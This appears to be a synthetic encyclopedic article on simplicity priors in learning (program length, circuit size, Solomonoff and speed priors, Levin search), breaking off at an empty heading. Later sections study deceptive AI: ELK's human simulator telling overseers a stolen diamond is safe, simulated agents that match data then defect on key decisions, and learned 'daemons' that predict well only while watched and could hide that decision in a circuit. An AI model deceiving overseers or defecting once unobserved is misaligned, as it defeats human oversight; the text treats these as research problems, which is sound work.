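# Simplicity Priors in Learning: Short Programs, Small Circuits and the Solutions They Favour

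## What it means to prefer a short program or a small circuit

In machine learning and the theory of induction, a simplicity prior is a learner's preference, held before it sees any data, for simple solutions over complicated ones. It formalises Occam's razor, and it is only as precise as the measure of simplicity it uses. Two measures from the theory of computation are the length of the shortest program that produces a solution and the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. These measures often rank solutions the same way, but when they don't, two learners using different measures can fit the same data equally well and still make different predictions on new inputs.

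### Why the data cannot choose

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown function that takes eight bits (zeros or ones) and returns one bit. There are 256 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 256 answers, and there are 2^256 such lists. *Code as data, data as code*, a chapter of an online textbook on computation, gives the general count as 2^(2^n) functions on n bits.

Once the learner has seen 100 different inputs with their correct outputs, 100 entries in the list are settled and 156 are still open, so 2^156 functions (about 10^47) fit the data perfectly. On any input outside the 100, exactly half of these functions return 1 and half return 0. More data rules out more functions, but those that remain still split evenly on every unseen input. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

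The learner therefore needs a prior, which machine-learning researchers also call an inductive bias, to choose among functions that fit the data equally well. A program prior favours functions with short programs, and a circuit prior favours functions with small circuits. These priors require exact definitions of program length and circuit size.

### Programs and circuits

The usual definition of a program starts from the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape of unbounded length, divided into cells that hold one symbol each, and a finite number of internal states. *Loops and infinity*, from the same textbook, describes how it runs. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell. A finite table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol it writes there, which state it enters, and whether it moves left,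 moves right, stays put or halts, though some machines never halt.

Lecture notes from HSE University in Moscow define a universal Turing machine as one that can simulate any other Turing machine. Once a universal machine is fixed, a program is a string of bits on its tape that tells it what to compute. The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it on that machine. Description length does not depend on running time, so a loop that runs ten times and a loop that runs a trillion times take nearly the same number of bits to write.

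A Boolean circuit consists of n input bits and a sequence of gates. Each gate applies a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, to input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, so there are no loops. The last gate gives the answer. *Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, defines the two standard measures. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the number on the longest path from an input to the output. Conventions differ on which gates to allow and which to count. The arithmetic below follows a permissive convention described in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), in which a gate may compute any of the 16 possible functions of two bits and size is the number of two-input gates.

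A gate's output can feed any number of later gates, so a circuit can compute an intermediate result once and use it many times. For example, adding three bits produces a sum bit and a carry bit. *Simplifier* (Averkov, Emdin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a circuit needs seven gates to compute the two separately, but only five if the carry reuses a gate from the sum.

Loops, on the other hand, take many gates, because a circuit has to lay out every step in advance. The University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation* turns a looping program into a circuit by drawing one row of gates for each time step, with each row computing the whole tape from the row before. A machine that runs for t steps on s cells of tape becomes a circuit whose size is at most a constant times s × t. In this sense, a circuit prior penalises long computations as well as long descriptions.

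The other large difference is in the input lengths they can handle. A Turing machine takes inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. Georgia Tech lecture notes give the example of a 32-bit adder, which handles shorter numbers correctly but cannot handle longer ones. Covering all lengths requires an infinite family of circuits, one per length, and the definition does not require the circuit for nine bits to resemble the one for eight.

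### One function written both ways

Parity illustrates all of this. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A Turing machine for parity needs two working states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" and moves right along the input, erasing each symbol and switching state whenever it reads a 1. Its state when it reaches the first blank cell is the answer. Four more states are enough to return to the start of the tape and write the answer there. With four tape symbols, the rule table has 6 × 4 = 24 entries. Each entry takes 7 bits (three for the new state, two for the symbol, two for the move), so the table takes 168 bits, plus a fixed overhead that depends on the universal machine. The total is the same whether the input has eight bits or a billion.

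A circuit can compute the parity of n bits by chaining together n − 1 XOR gates, each of which returns the parity of two bits. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because fewer gates cannot connect all n inputs to the output. To compare the circuit with the program, we also need to measure its size in bits. *Notes for Lecture 2* (Trevisan, 2008) gives a compact encoding that numbers the inputs and gates, then records each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. With 16 gate types, s gates on n inputs take about s × (2 log2(s + n) + 4) bits. For n = 8, the circuit has 7 gates and takes about 83 bits, half the length of the program. The program is shorter from n = 14 onward. At n = 1,000, the circuit has 999 gates and takes about 25,900 bits.

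The number of gates a circuit needs depends on which gates are allowed. With only AND, OR and NOT, the smallest circuit for the parity of n bits has exactly 3(n − 1) gates, even when the NOTs aren't counted. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) credits Schnorr with the proof that no smaller circuit exists. Limiting the depth can raise the count by far more than that factor of three. The 999 XOR gates that compute the parity of a thousand bits have a depth of only 10 when arranged as a balanced tree. But a two-layer circuit, an OR of many ANDs, needs at least 2^(n − 1) AND terms, as *Separating Circuits* (2021) sets out. That is 128 terms for eight bits, and more terms for a thousand bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

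Both of these solutions capture the rule, but a learner could also just memorise the training examples in a lookup table and return a default answer, say 0, for everything else. With m examples of n bits each, the table takes m × (n + 1) bits, so 100 examples of 1,000 bits take 100,100 bits. The table is even worse as a circuit, because it needs a chain of 999 AND gates to recognise each example whose answer is 1. If there are 50 such examples, the circuit needs 49,999 gates, including 49 OR gates to combine the chains. The table gets every training example right but only about half of new inputs.

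So both priors prefer the parity rule to the lookup table, but this does not mean that they find the parity rule. With only 100 training examples of 1,000 bits each, there is always a smaller circuit that matches every label by computing the XOR of at most 100 of the input positions. It exists because the examples amount to 100 linear equations, and a solvable system of 100 equations has a solution that uses at most 100 of the unknowns. This circuit needs at most 99 gates, a tenth of what parity needs, but it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs.

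| Solution | Cost at n = 1,000 | New input of 1,000 bits | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping program for parity | 168 bits plus overhead | Correct | Correct |
| Circuit of XOR gates | 999 gates, about 25,900 bits | Correct | No wires for the extra bits |
| XOR of at most 100 positions | At most 99 gates, about 2,400 bits | Right half the time | No wires for the extra bits |
| Lookup table of 100 examples | 100,100 bits | Default answer, right about half the time | Default answer |

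Relatively few random examples are needed to rule out every circuit smaller than the parity circuit. Any such circuit ignores at least one input bit. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the circuit's output, so the circuit agrees with parity on exactly half of all inputs, and each random example has an even chance of exposing it. By the encoding above, there are fewer than 2^70 circuits with six gates or fewer on eight inputs, so after 80 random examples the chance that any of them still fits is below one in a thousand. For 1,000 bits, roughly 25,900 examples are enough, out of 2^1000 possible inputs. Needing so few examples is the main reason to want a simplicity prior. But the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training examples, and it depends on the true rule being simple in the chosen measure.

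The two measures can also rank the same function very differently. A small circuit always gives a fairly short program, since one can write down the gates and attach a fixed interpreter, but a short program can compute a function that has no small circuit. Trevisan proves that for every n from 11 upwards, some function on n bits has no circuit of 2^n/4n gates. A program can go through all the functions on n bits in order and compute the first one that no circuit of that size computes. This program is short, although it would run for an absurdly long time. At n = 20 the function it computes needs more than 13,000 gates, and the bound nearly doubles with each further bit. A program prior therefore ranks this function among the simplest, while a circuit prior ranks it among the most complex.

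### A camera, a diamond and two ways to answer

Parity has a known right answer, and anyone can check any row of its table. The problem is harder when people can check only some of the rows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, describes such a case.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. It uses a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the ones whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

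In that case, the predictor's internal state has to reflect the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the predictor that shares its internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People provide the training data by labelling situations simple enough for them to be confident of what happened. These can include attempts at tampering, but only obvious ones.

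Two different question-answerers fit such labels. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's model of the world. If that model tracks what occupies each point in the room, for example, the translator searches the points for the diamond and reports its position in human terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A program can search the points with one short loop, whereas a circuit needs gates for every point. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works through the inferences a person would make from them, and reports the person's conclusion.

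The person's conclusion is true on every training example, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people cannot detect. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, describes two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so a system that relied on it would have a strong incentive to choose plans that fool the camera.

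This is underdetermination again, but unlike with the eight-bit function, collecting more data of the same kind does not help. People cannot supply trustworthy labels for tampering that they cannot detect, so the inputs that would separate the two question-answerers are off-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain. Even flawless labels fit both answerers equally well, so, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, the system has no reason to prefer telling the truth to saying what the questioner believes. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the honest answerer does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

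Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already has a model of the scene and translating that model may be the most natural way to answer. But they did not think it was safe to rely on this. They also granted that their worked example, in which the predictor and the human both use tidy networks of probabilities, is a simplification. They expected a real model to be messier, which if anything would make honest answers harder to obtain. The problem remains open, and Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still working out a precise formal statement of it.

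To answer questions, the direct translator needs a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and the human simulator needs a working model of how a person draws conclusions from a video. Researchers have argued since 2020 about which of these takes fewer bits, and since 2021 about which takes fewer gates.

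## From the shortest program to the fastest, 1964 to 2016

The program prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who in 1964 published a general method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. His method ignores how long programs run, and nobody can carry it out. Leonid Levin in the 1970s and Jürgen Schmidhuber from the 1990s added a penalty for running time. A heavier penalty leads to a circuit prior.

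### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose someone feeds a universal machine with fair coin flips. The machine reads a new bit whenever its computation calls for one, and prints its output one bit at a time. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so M(x) is a sum over programs, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write as

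M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next bit will be 0 if M(x0) is larger than M(x1), and 1 if it is smaller.

If a program of K bits generates the sequence, this learner makes at most K errors over the whole infinite sequence. The value of M for the part seen so far starts at 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because this program alone contributes that much. Each time the learner predicts wrongly, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so M falls by at least half. That can happen at most K times before M reaches 2^(−K). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites this bound.

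If the sequence is noisy, even someone who knows the true probabilities will make errors. Let L be that person's expected total loss. According to Filan and colleagues, if some program can compute the true probabilities, the expected total loss of Solomonoff's learner is at most L plus a term that grows like √L.

No program can compute M, however, because the learner would have to know which programs print x, and a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x later. Running the programs for longer can only raise the total weight of those found to print x. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a manuscript from 2000, Schmidhuber notes that no computable function gives the stage at which this total reaches M(x).

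The error bound also implies that no program can compute M. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to generate an infinite sequence by always choosing the bit that M makes less likely. The learner would get every bit of this sequence wrong. But the sequence has a program of finite length, so the bound allows only finitely many errors on it.

### The choice of machine

All the lengths in the formula depend on the universal machine, and Solomonoff's theory does not fix one. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

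K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

where K_U(x) is the description length of x on U. The proof is one line long: V can simulate U, so any program for U becomes a program for V once an interpreter of c bits stands in front of it. Switching machines therefore adds at most c to the bound on errors. Over an infinite sequence, a fixed number of extra errors is negligible.

The choice of universal machine may matter on finite data. Leike and Hutter note that when the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees that the learner makes fewer than m errors. They also construct deliberately bad universal machines for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's prior. A version of one of their constructions also spoils prediction. Let V be a machine that reads a million bits, runs a universal machine U on the rest of the program, and flips the k-th bit of U's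 output whenever the k-th of the million bits is a 1. If coin flips determine the program, the first million bits of V's output are also coin flips, whatever U does. After 900,000 zeros in a row, a learner that uses V would therefore still give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next bit.

V is a universal machine, and U can simulate it with a short routine plus the number one million. The theorem also holds here, with a constant of about a million bits for running U's programs on V.

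Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, but ruling it out by allowing only natural machines requires a definition of "natural", and Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another option is to require that the machine and a reference machine have short interpreters for each other, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

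Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves more generally that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, one can choose a universal language that ranks those hypotheses by length in any desired order.

Contrived machines exaggerate the problem, and two sensible machines might be able to interpret each other with programs of only about 1,000 bits. But switching between them can still change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2^1000. If the direct translator and the human simulator differ in length by a few hundred bits, the choice of machine could decide which is shorter.

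### Levin's search and the price of time

Levin found a way to search through programs without getting stuck on those that never finish. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), his 1973 paper stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term, but contained no hint of how to build it.

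The method works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of at most i bits, giving each program of ℓ bits 2^(i − ℓ) steps. It checks each output and stops if one solves the problem. Otherwise it moves on to phase i + 1, which doubles every program's step limit and adds programs one bit longer. A program that loops forever is cut off at its limit in each phase, so it can't stall the search.

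If no program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1) in total. A program of ℓ bits that solves the problem in t steps, including the check, finishes in the first phase where i is at least ℓ + log2 t, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps.

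cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, a 2026 software project, shows the method at work on a small scale. The task is to count the 1s in a string of 100 bits, given three strings with their correct counts. Programs are sequences of simple instructions that take three bits each. The solution has five instructions, so it is 15 bits long, and it needs 402 steps. In phase 23 a 15-bit program gets 256 steps, which is too few, and in phase 24 it gets 512. The search found it there, after trying 770,603 programs in about one second, and it counted correctly on all 200 new strings.

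The factor 2^ℓ counts as a constant because it does not depend on the problem instance. A factoring program has the same length whether the number has 50 digits or 5,000. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that searching through the answers themselves takes time exponential in the length of the answer. Levin's search is therefore far faster for long answers.

In practice, though, the constant is too large for the method to be usable. For a solver of 100 bits, 2^ℓ is about 10^30, and a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need some 40,000 years even if the solver itself took a single step. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, observes that no universal search can reduce the slowdown to a polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to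 check is also easy to solve. Levin himself returned to these constants in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), describing them as an important issue that people mostly avoid.

The search reaches programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time. The smallest value of this sum for a given output x is its Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = min over p of ℓ(p) + log2 t(p, x),

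where t(p, x) is the time program p takes to print x. One extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time, so a trillion steps cost only 40 bits. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Frontier Search*, point out that this exchange rate is only one choice, and that some problems give good reason to favour short programs much more strongly over fast ones, or the reverse.

Even a logarithmic penalty for running time is large for the short program that tries functions in order until it finds one with no small circuit. On 20-bit inputs, every function that returns 0 outside the last 8,192 entries of its table has a circuit of fewer than 13,000 gates. The program must therefore reject at least 2^8192 functions first, so the logarithm of its running time alone exceeds 8,000.

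### The speed prior

Schmidhuber turned the same idea into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and devoted a separate paper to it in 2002. He based the prior on the postulate that all the outputs that take longer than t steps to compute should together receive a probability of at most about 1/t.

A random procedure defines the speed prior. It tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that took i tosses, sets a time budget of 2^i steps. It then runs a universal machine, tossing the coin to choose each program bit the machine reads and halving the budget each time. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x. Later authors use "speed prior" for any prior over programs that penalises running time as well as length, and some also apply the term to circuit priors.

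Filan, Hutter and Leike showed that Schmidhuber's prior gives each program a weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t, where ℓ is its length and t its running time, so it penalizes length twice. They proposed a variant, S_Kt, with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus the program's score under Kt. The halving argument works for this variant too. If a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in t steps, the learner makes at most ℓ + log2 t errors on them. With a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, that is at most 140 errors in the first million bits, compared with at most 100 for Solomonoff's learner, so penalizing running time reduces accuracy very little.

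| Prior | Weight of a program | Errors on a noiseless sequence | Time to compute the prior, in the worst case | The same, on a sequence a program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | 2^(−ℓ) | At most ℓ | Not computable | Not computable |
| S_Kt | 2^(−ℓ)/t | At most ℓ + log2 t | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | About 2^(−2ℓ)/t | About 2ℓ + log2 t | Exponential | Polynomial |

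The two speed priors differ on noisy data. A program that reproduces 1,000 random coin flips has to contain them, which adds about 1,000 bits to its length, and Schmidhuber's prior penalises these bits twice. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt predicts well whenever a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. Its extra loss over n predictions is then at most on the order of √(n log n). Their proof does not work for Schmidhuber's prior, and they suspect that the result does not hold for it either.

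Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a polynomial-time program could always output the bit that the prior makes less likely. The learner would then get every bit wrong, but it can make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. Filan and colleagues conclude more generally that each of these priors can predict a whole class of sequences only because it lies outside that class.

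A speed prior favours fast programs completely in the limit of infinite data, but only weakly on finite data. If one program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then the combined share of the weight held by all programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) tends to zero as n grows. On finite data, a program that is 30 bits shorter than its rival still has the larger weight under S_Kt unless it is more than a billion times slower.

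### From programs to circuits

A circuit prior penalises running time much more heavily. The closest measure of program complexity is KT. Unlike Kt, it adds the full running time instead of its logarithm, and it counts only the time needed to produce one bit of the output. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) defines KT(x), for a string x, as the smallest possible sum of the length of a description d and the time a universal machine needs to produce any requested bit of x from d. The machine can jump to any position in d.

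If x lists a function's values on all n-bit inputs, computing one bit of x means computing the function's value on one input. A short program that takes a trillion steps per answer therefore has a score of about a trillion under KT.

Eric Allender and colleagues proved in *Power from Random Strings* (2006) that KT and circuit size are polynomially related. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) gives the polynomials. Write κ for the KT of the function's table and s for the size of its smallest circuit, here counting inputs and connections as well as gates. Then for some constant C, and apart from finitely many small cases,

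s ≤ C κ² (κ² + n) and κ ≤ C s² (log s + log n).

Both directions follow from translations. A list of a circuit's gates can serve as a description, because the machine can evaluate the gates one after another for any given input. A description can be turned into a circuit by building in its bits as constants and unrolling the machine's run into rows of gates, as with any looping program.

So a circuit prior is close to a speed prior whose penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the match is loose. With κ = 1,000 and n = 1,000, the first inequality allows s to be as large as 10^12 times C. The theorem reliably separates functions that need exponentially large circuits from those that don't, but it doesn't establish which of two functions with modest circuits has the smaller one. A direct translator and a human simulator may well be two such functions.

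Most functions are complex by any of these measures. In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that nearly all functions on n bits need about 2^n/n gates. With 16 gate types, there are at most (16(s + n)²)^s lists of s gates. Renumbering the gates does not change what a circuit computes, so this counts each circuit about s! times. Dividing by s! leaves roughly 2^(s log2 s) circuits, which is enough for all 2^(2^n) functions only if s is at least about 2^n/n. For n = 20 that is around 50,000 gates, and fewer than one function in 2^10,000 has a circuit of 49,000 gates or fewer.

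By a similar counting argument, fewer than one function in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than its full table of answers. Each prior therefore concentrates its weight on a tiny minority of functions, and the two minorities overlap but are not the same.

### What a short code guarantees

The best-known candidate for a theorem that would show which minority to bet on is the Occam bound, which Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987 in *Occam's Razor*. In the simplest version, the learner fixes a code that assigns bit strings to functions, then looks at m random examples and finds a function that fits them all and has a b-bit codeword.

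The proof generalises the count that ruled out small circuits for parity. A bad function, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most 2^b functions have b-bit codewords, so the chance that any bad one among them survives is at most 2^b × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

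For a function with a 1,000-bit codeword, an error rate of at most 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this comes to about 70,700 examples.

This proof assumes nothing about the code except that it has at most 2^b codewords of b bits, so the codewords can be programs for a Turing machine or lists of gates. A circuit of 60 gates on 20 inputs takes about 1,000 bits to write down, so it gets the same guarantee as a 1,000-bit program. Shuffling the codewords at random before seeing any data would make short strings stand for arbitrary functions, but it would not change the bound.

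Shuffling makes it far less likely that a function with a short codeword fits the data, and the bound applies only if the learner finds such a function. The code must also be chosen before the learner sees the data, since otherwise the learner could give the codeword "0" to a lookup table of the examples. If the direct translator has the shorter code in one language and the human simulator in another, learners using either language get equally valid guarantees for inputs like those in training.

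### Short programs that write a network

In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber tested how a well-suited programming language can help a neural network. He used a randomised form of Levin's search to look for short, fast programs that output the network's weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts.

*Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) describes and reproduces the set-up. The network is a single linear unit that multiplies each of 100 input bits by a weight and adds up the results. In the first task it has to count the 1s in the input, so every weight should be 1. In the second it has to add up the positions of the 1s, so each weight should equal its own position. Each task has only three training examples. The programs use an assembler-like language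 with 13 instructions, and the search accepts a program only if the resulting network gets all three examples exactly right.

Three examples give three equations for 100 unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight only when its input is 1 in some example. If the examples are random strings, about 12 of the 100 inputs are 0 in all three, so their weights keep their starting values. The search over programs avoids this problem because a program writes all the weights by one rule.

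Piepenbrock and Brugman's version tried 74 programs on the counting task and found two that fit, each four numbers long. Both programs write the value 1 and jump back to the start until all the weights are in place, and they were correct on all the test inputs. Piepenbrock and Brugman found the same solutions as Schmidhuber on both tasks. cybertronai also re-created the second task, using its own language and searching directly for the function. The program it found was correct on 200 new inputs, and feeding it one 1-bit at a time recovered exactly the correct weights.

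Schmidhuber reported generalisation that no earlier neural network algorithm could match on what he called "certain toy problems", but he wrote that much remained to be done before the method could work on a large scale. The Occam bound cannot explain his success. For a 15-bit program, three examples and a 5% chance of failure, it limits the error rate to 450%, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Each example fixed a whole number instead of a single bit, which helped by making accidental fits rarer, but the main reason was that the right weights had extremely short programs in the language he searched. A program for a hundred unrelated weights would have to spell out each one, making it far too long for any such search to find.

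One of the two four-number programs was that short partly because of how the instructions were numbered. It writes the contents of its own first cell, which holds the code for the "output" instruction, and that code happens to be 1. With a different numbering, the same program would fill the network with some other number.

In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced the language of assembler-like instructions with one of frequency coefficients, which they considered more natural and often more practical. A few low-frequency coefficients can describe weights that vary smoothly across a network, so networks with such weights are simple in the new language.

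## Does the simplest solution contain an agent? The debate since 2011

A program prior puts no limit on running time, and a few simple rules can produce living things if they run for long enough. The shortest program that fits the data might therefore simulate a world containing an agent that chooses to match the data and might later choose not to. Researchers have debated this possibility since 2011, and since 2018 they have also debated whether small circuits avoid it.

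### A short program with a world inside

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, raised an early version of the problem in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). He considered attempts to define a person mathematically by the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If our universe is deterministic and has short laws, that program may consist of little more than those laws, so it would not describe the person in particular. An agent with far greater resources could also interfere by simulating the person and controlling the simulated surroundings to shape the person's behaviour without the person noticing. Changes to the complexity measure might fix one or another of these problems, but he saw no easy fix for all of them.

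In 2016 Christiano extended the worry to Solomonoff's prior, which is also called the universal prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, wrote up the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Some universes have such simple laws and starting conditions that a short program can simulate them. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
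2. The simulation can run for as long as it likes. In some of these universes life evolves, and agents gradually take control of more and more, because control helps with almost any goal.
3. The program has to output bits, so it must specify where in the simulated universe to read them, for example from one cell at regular intervals. In some programs, the agents control that place.
4. Agents who work this out have a reason to exploit it. Somebody elsewhere may be making important decisions with Solomonoff's prior, and the agents can influence the predictions.
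5. The agents therefore output exactly the data that the decision-maker has seen so far, which keeps their program in the running. When an important decision comes up, they switch to whatever output serves their goals.

The program specifies only the laws of the agents' universe and a place to read from, not the agents' cunning. The competing intended model has to specify the laws of our universe and identify the camera or instrument that supplies the data.

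Suppose the two sets of laws take the same number of bits, and picking out our camera takes C bits. The agents' program doesn't have to specify our camera, because the agents choose a target themselves, and they choose only among data streams on which something important depends. If one stream in a quadrillion is important, a random choice among the important streams picks ours with probability 10^15 × 2^(−C), which is equivalent to specifying it with about C − 50 bits. The agents' program outweighs the intended model if specifying a place they control takes fewer than 50 bits. If it takes 20 bits, their program has about a billion times the weight of the intended model. The argument depends entirely on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

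Solomonoff's error bound still holds, so the agents can cause only a limited number of errors. But the bound doesn't account for how much harm each error does, and agents who can wait will save their errors for the decisions that matter most.

### Could the agents do it?

The agents have to predict our data to imitate it, but their program need not be longer than the predictor. A short program can generate and run a much longer one, just as a few rules can give rise to a civilisation that builds a predictor. The agents' program does take longer to run than the predictor alone, since it has to carry out the predictor's computation and also simulate everything else in their universe.

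Other objections concern whether the agents can influence what a program prints. A program that reads one cell from the first step onwards will have printed an enormous number of bits before any life exists. However, "read from this camera on Earth" is also a complicated instruction, so the agents only need to influence a place that is simpler to specify than the camera.

They also can't see from inside their universe which part of it the program reads. A landmark that looks prominent to them may have no connection to the output. One proposal in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* is that they would run many historical simulations to learn who relies on such predictors and how these people define the prior and connect it to sensors. They would then list the ways their own universe might produce the output, and work on those they can influence with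 little effort. This could take a lot of resources and gain them little influence, especially if agents in many universes compete. But if most agents decide that it isn't worth the effort, the few who try get more influence each.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic problem. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so beings inside a program can neither use it nor exactly simulate anyone who does. The argument therefore works only if understanding a prior well enough to manipulate it takes less computing power than using it. A reply to that post argues that such gaps are very common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. This seems right. Nobody had to compute Solomonoff's prior to prove its error bound, for example. But manipulating one particular decision takes far more detailed knowledge of the prior, and the reply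 doesn't show that the beings could get it.

Matolcsi (2024) argued, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the argument does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. Suppose humanity asks a superintelligent predictor, which always tries to predict accurately, whether its president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the predictor reasons that short simulations of such a moment take few resources, so it is probably in one, and that whoever runs the simulation probably has values closer to the aliens'. The simulators could arrange for the simulated president to approve only of giving in. The predictor therefore forecasts approval for giving in, and if it is actually in the real world, humanity gives up territory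 unnecessarily.

In this version the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's version a single simulation can be enough if it has a short description. Matolcsi thinks the problem is mostly that people ask the predictor only for a probability, when they care about how much is at stake if it is in the real world. If he is right, changing the prior over programs would not by itself protect people from a predictor that reasons this way. He also concedes that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

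### The conjecture about minimal circuits

By 2018 Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's prior had this problem, and he suspected that the cause was "too much compute". A small penalty on computation might not help. S_Kt, a speed prior, adds one bit for each doubling of running time, so a simulation of 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits, and an intended model that simulates our universe would incur a similar penalty. A circuit prior penalises every step, so no circuit of realistic size could contain the history of a universe.

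But an agent can arise without a universe of its own. Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, described a learned agent, or daemon, found in a search for good predictors. It has its own goal, and it predicts well perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it may stop predicting well and output whatever serves its goal.

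Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains such an agent. The agent uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well, and in training it always concludes that it should. A circuit with that conclusion built in doesn't need those gates, so it is smaller, and it can never decide to predict badly.

We can prove this intuition for a circuit that keeps this answer on a single wire. Suppose a gate d outputs 1 on every training input, and the circuit returns an accurate prediction p when d is 1 and a self-serving prediction q when d is 0. Choosing between them takes three gates: d AND p, (NOT d) AND q, and an OR of the two. If we replace d with the constant 1, the output is just p. We can then remove all three gates, along with d and every gate used only to compute d or q, without changing the output on any training input. More generally,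 no gate in a smallest circuit can have the same output on all training inputs, because we could build the constant into the gates that read it and remove the original gate.

However, a circuit need not keep the decision d on one wire. It could carry an input bit r on one wire and r XOR d on another. Neither wire is constant, but together they determine d. Christiano's extreme case is an agent hidden by cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can feasibly work out how. No efficient procedure can turn such a circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. He concluded that a proof can't work by giving an efficient way to construct the smaller circuit, which rules out most of the obvious strategies. The conjecture could still be true, because it only requires that a smaller circuit exists.

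He thought the lack of a precise definition of a daemon was an even more serious difficulty. He expected work on the problem to produce better concepts, so he didn't want to wait for them before starting.

He also thought that the answer mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods include a strong simplicity prior. For example, many neural networks reuse the same weights, so a long computation can have a short description. He chose the question because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and because he thought it was deeply similar to more important problems.

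### Agents that the circuit needs

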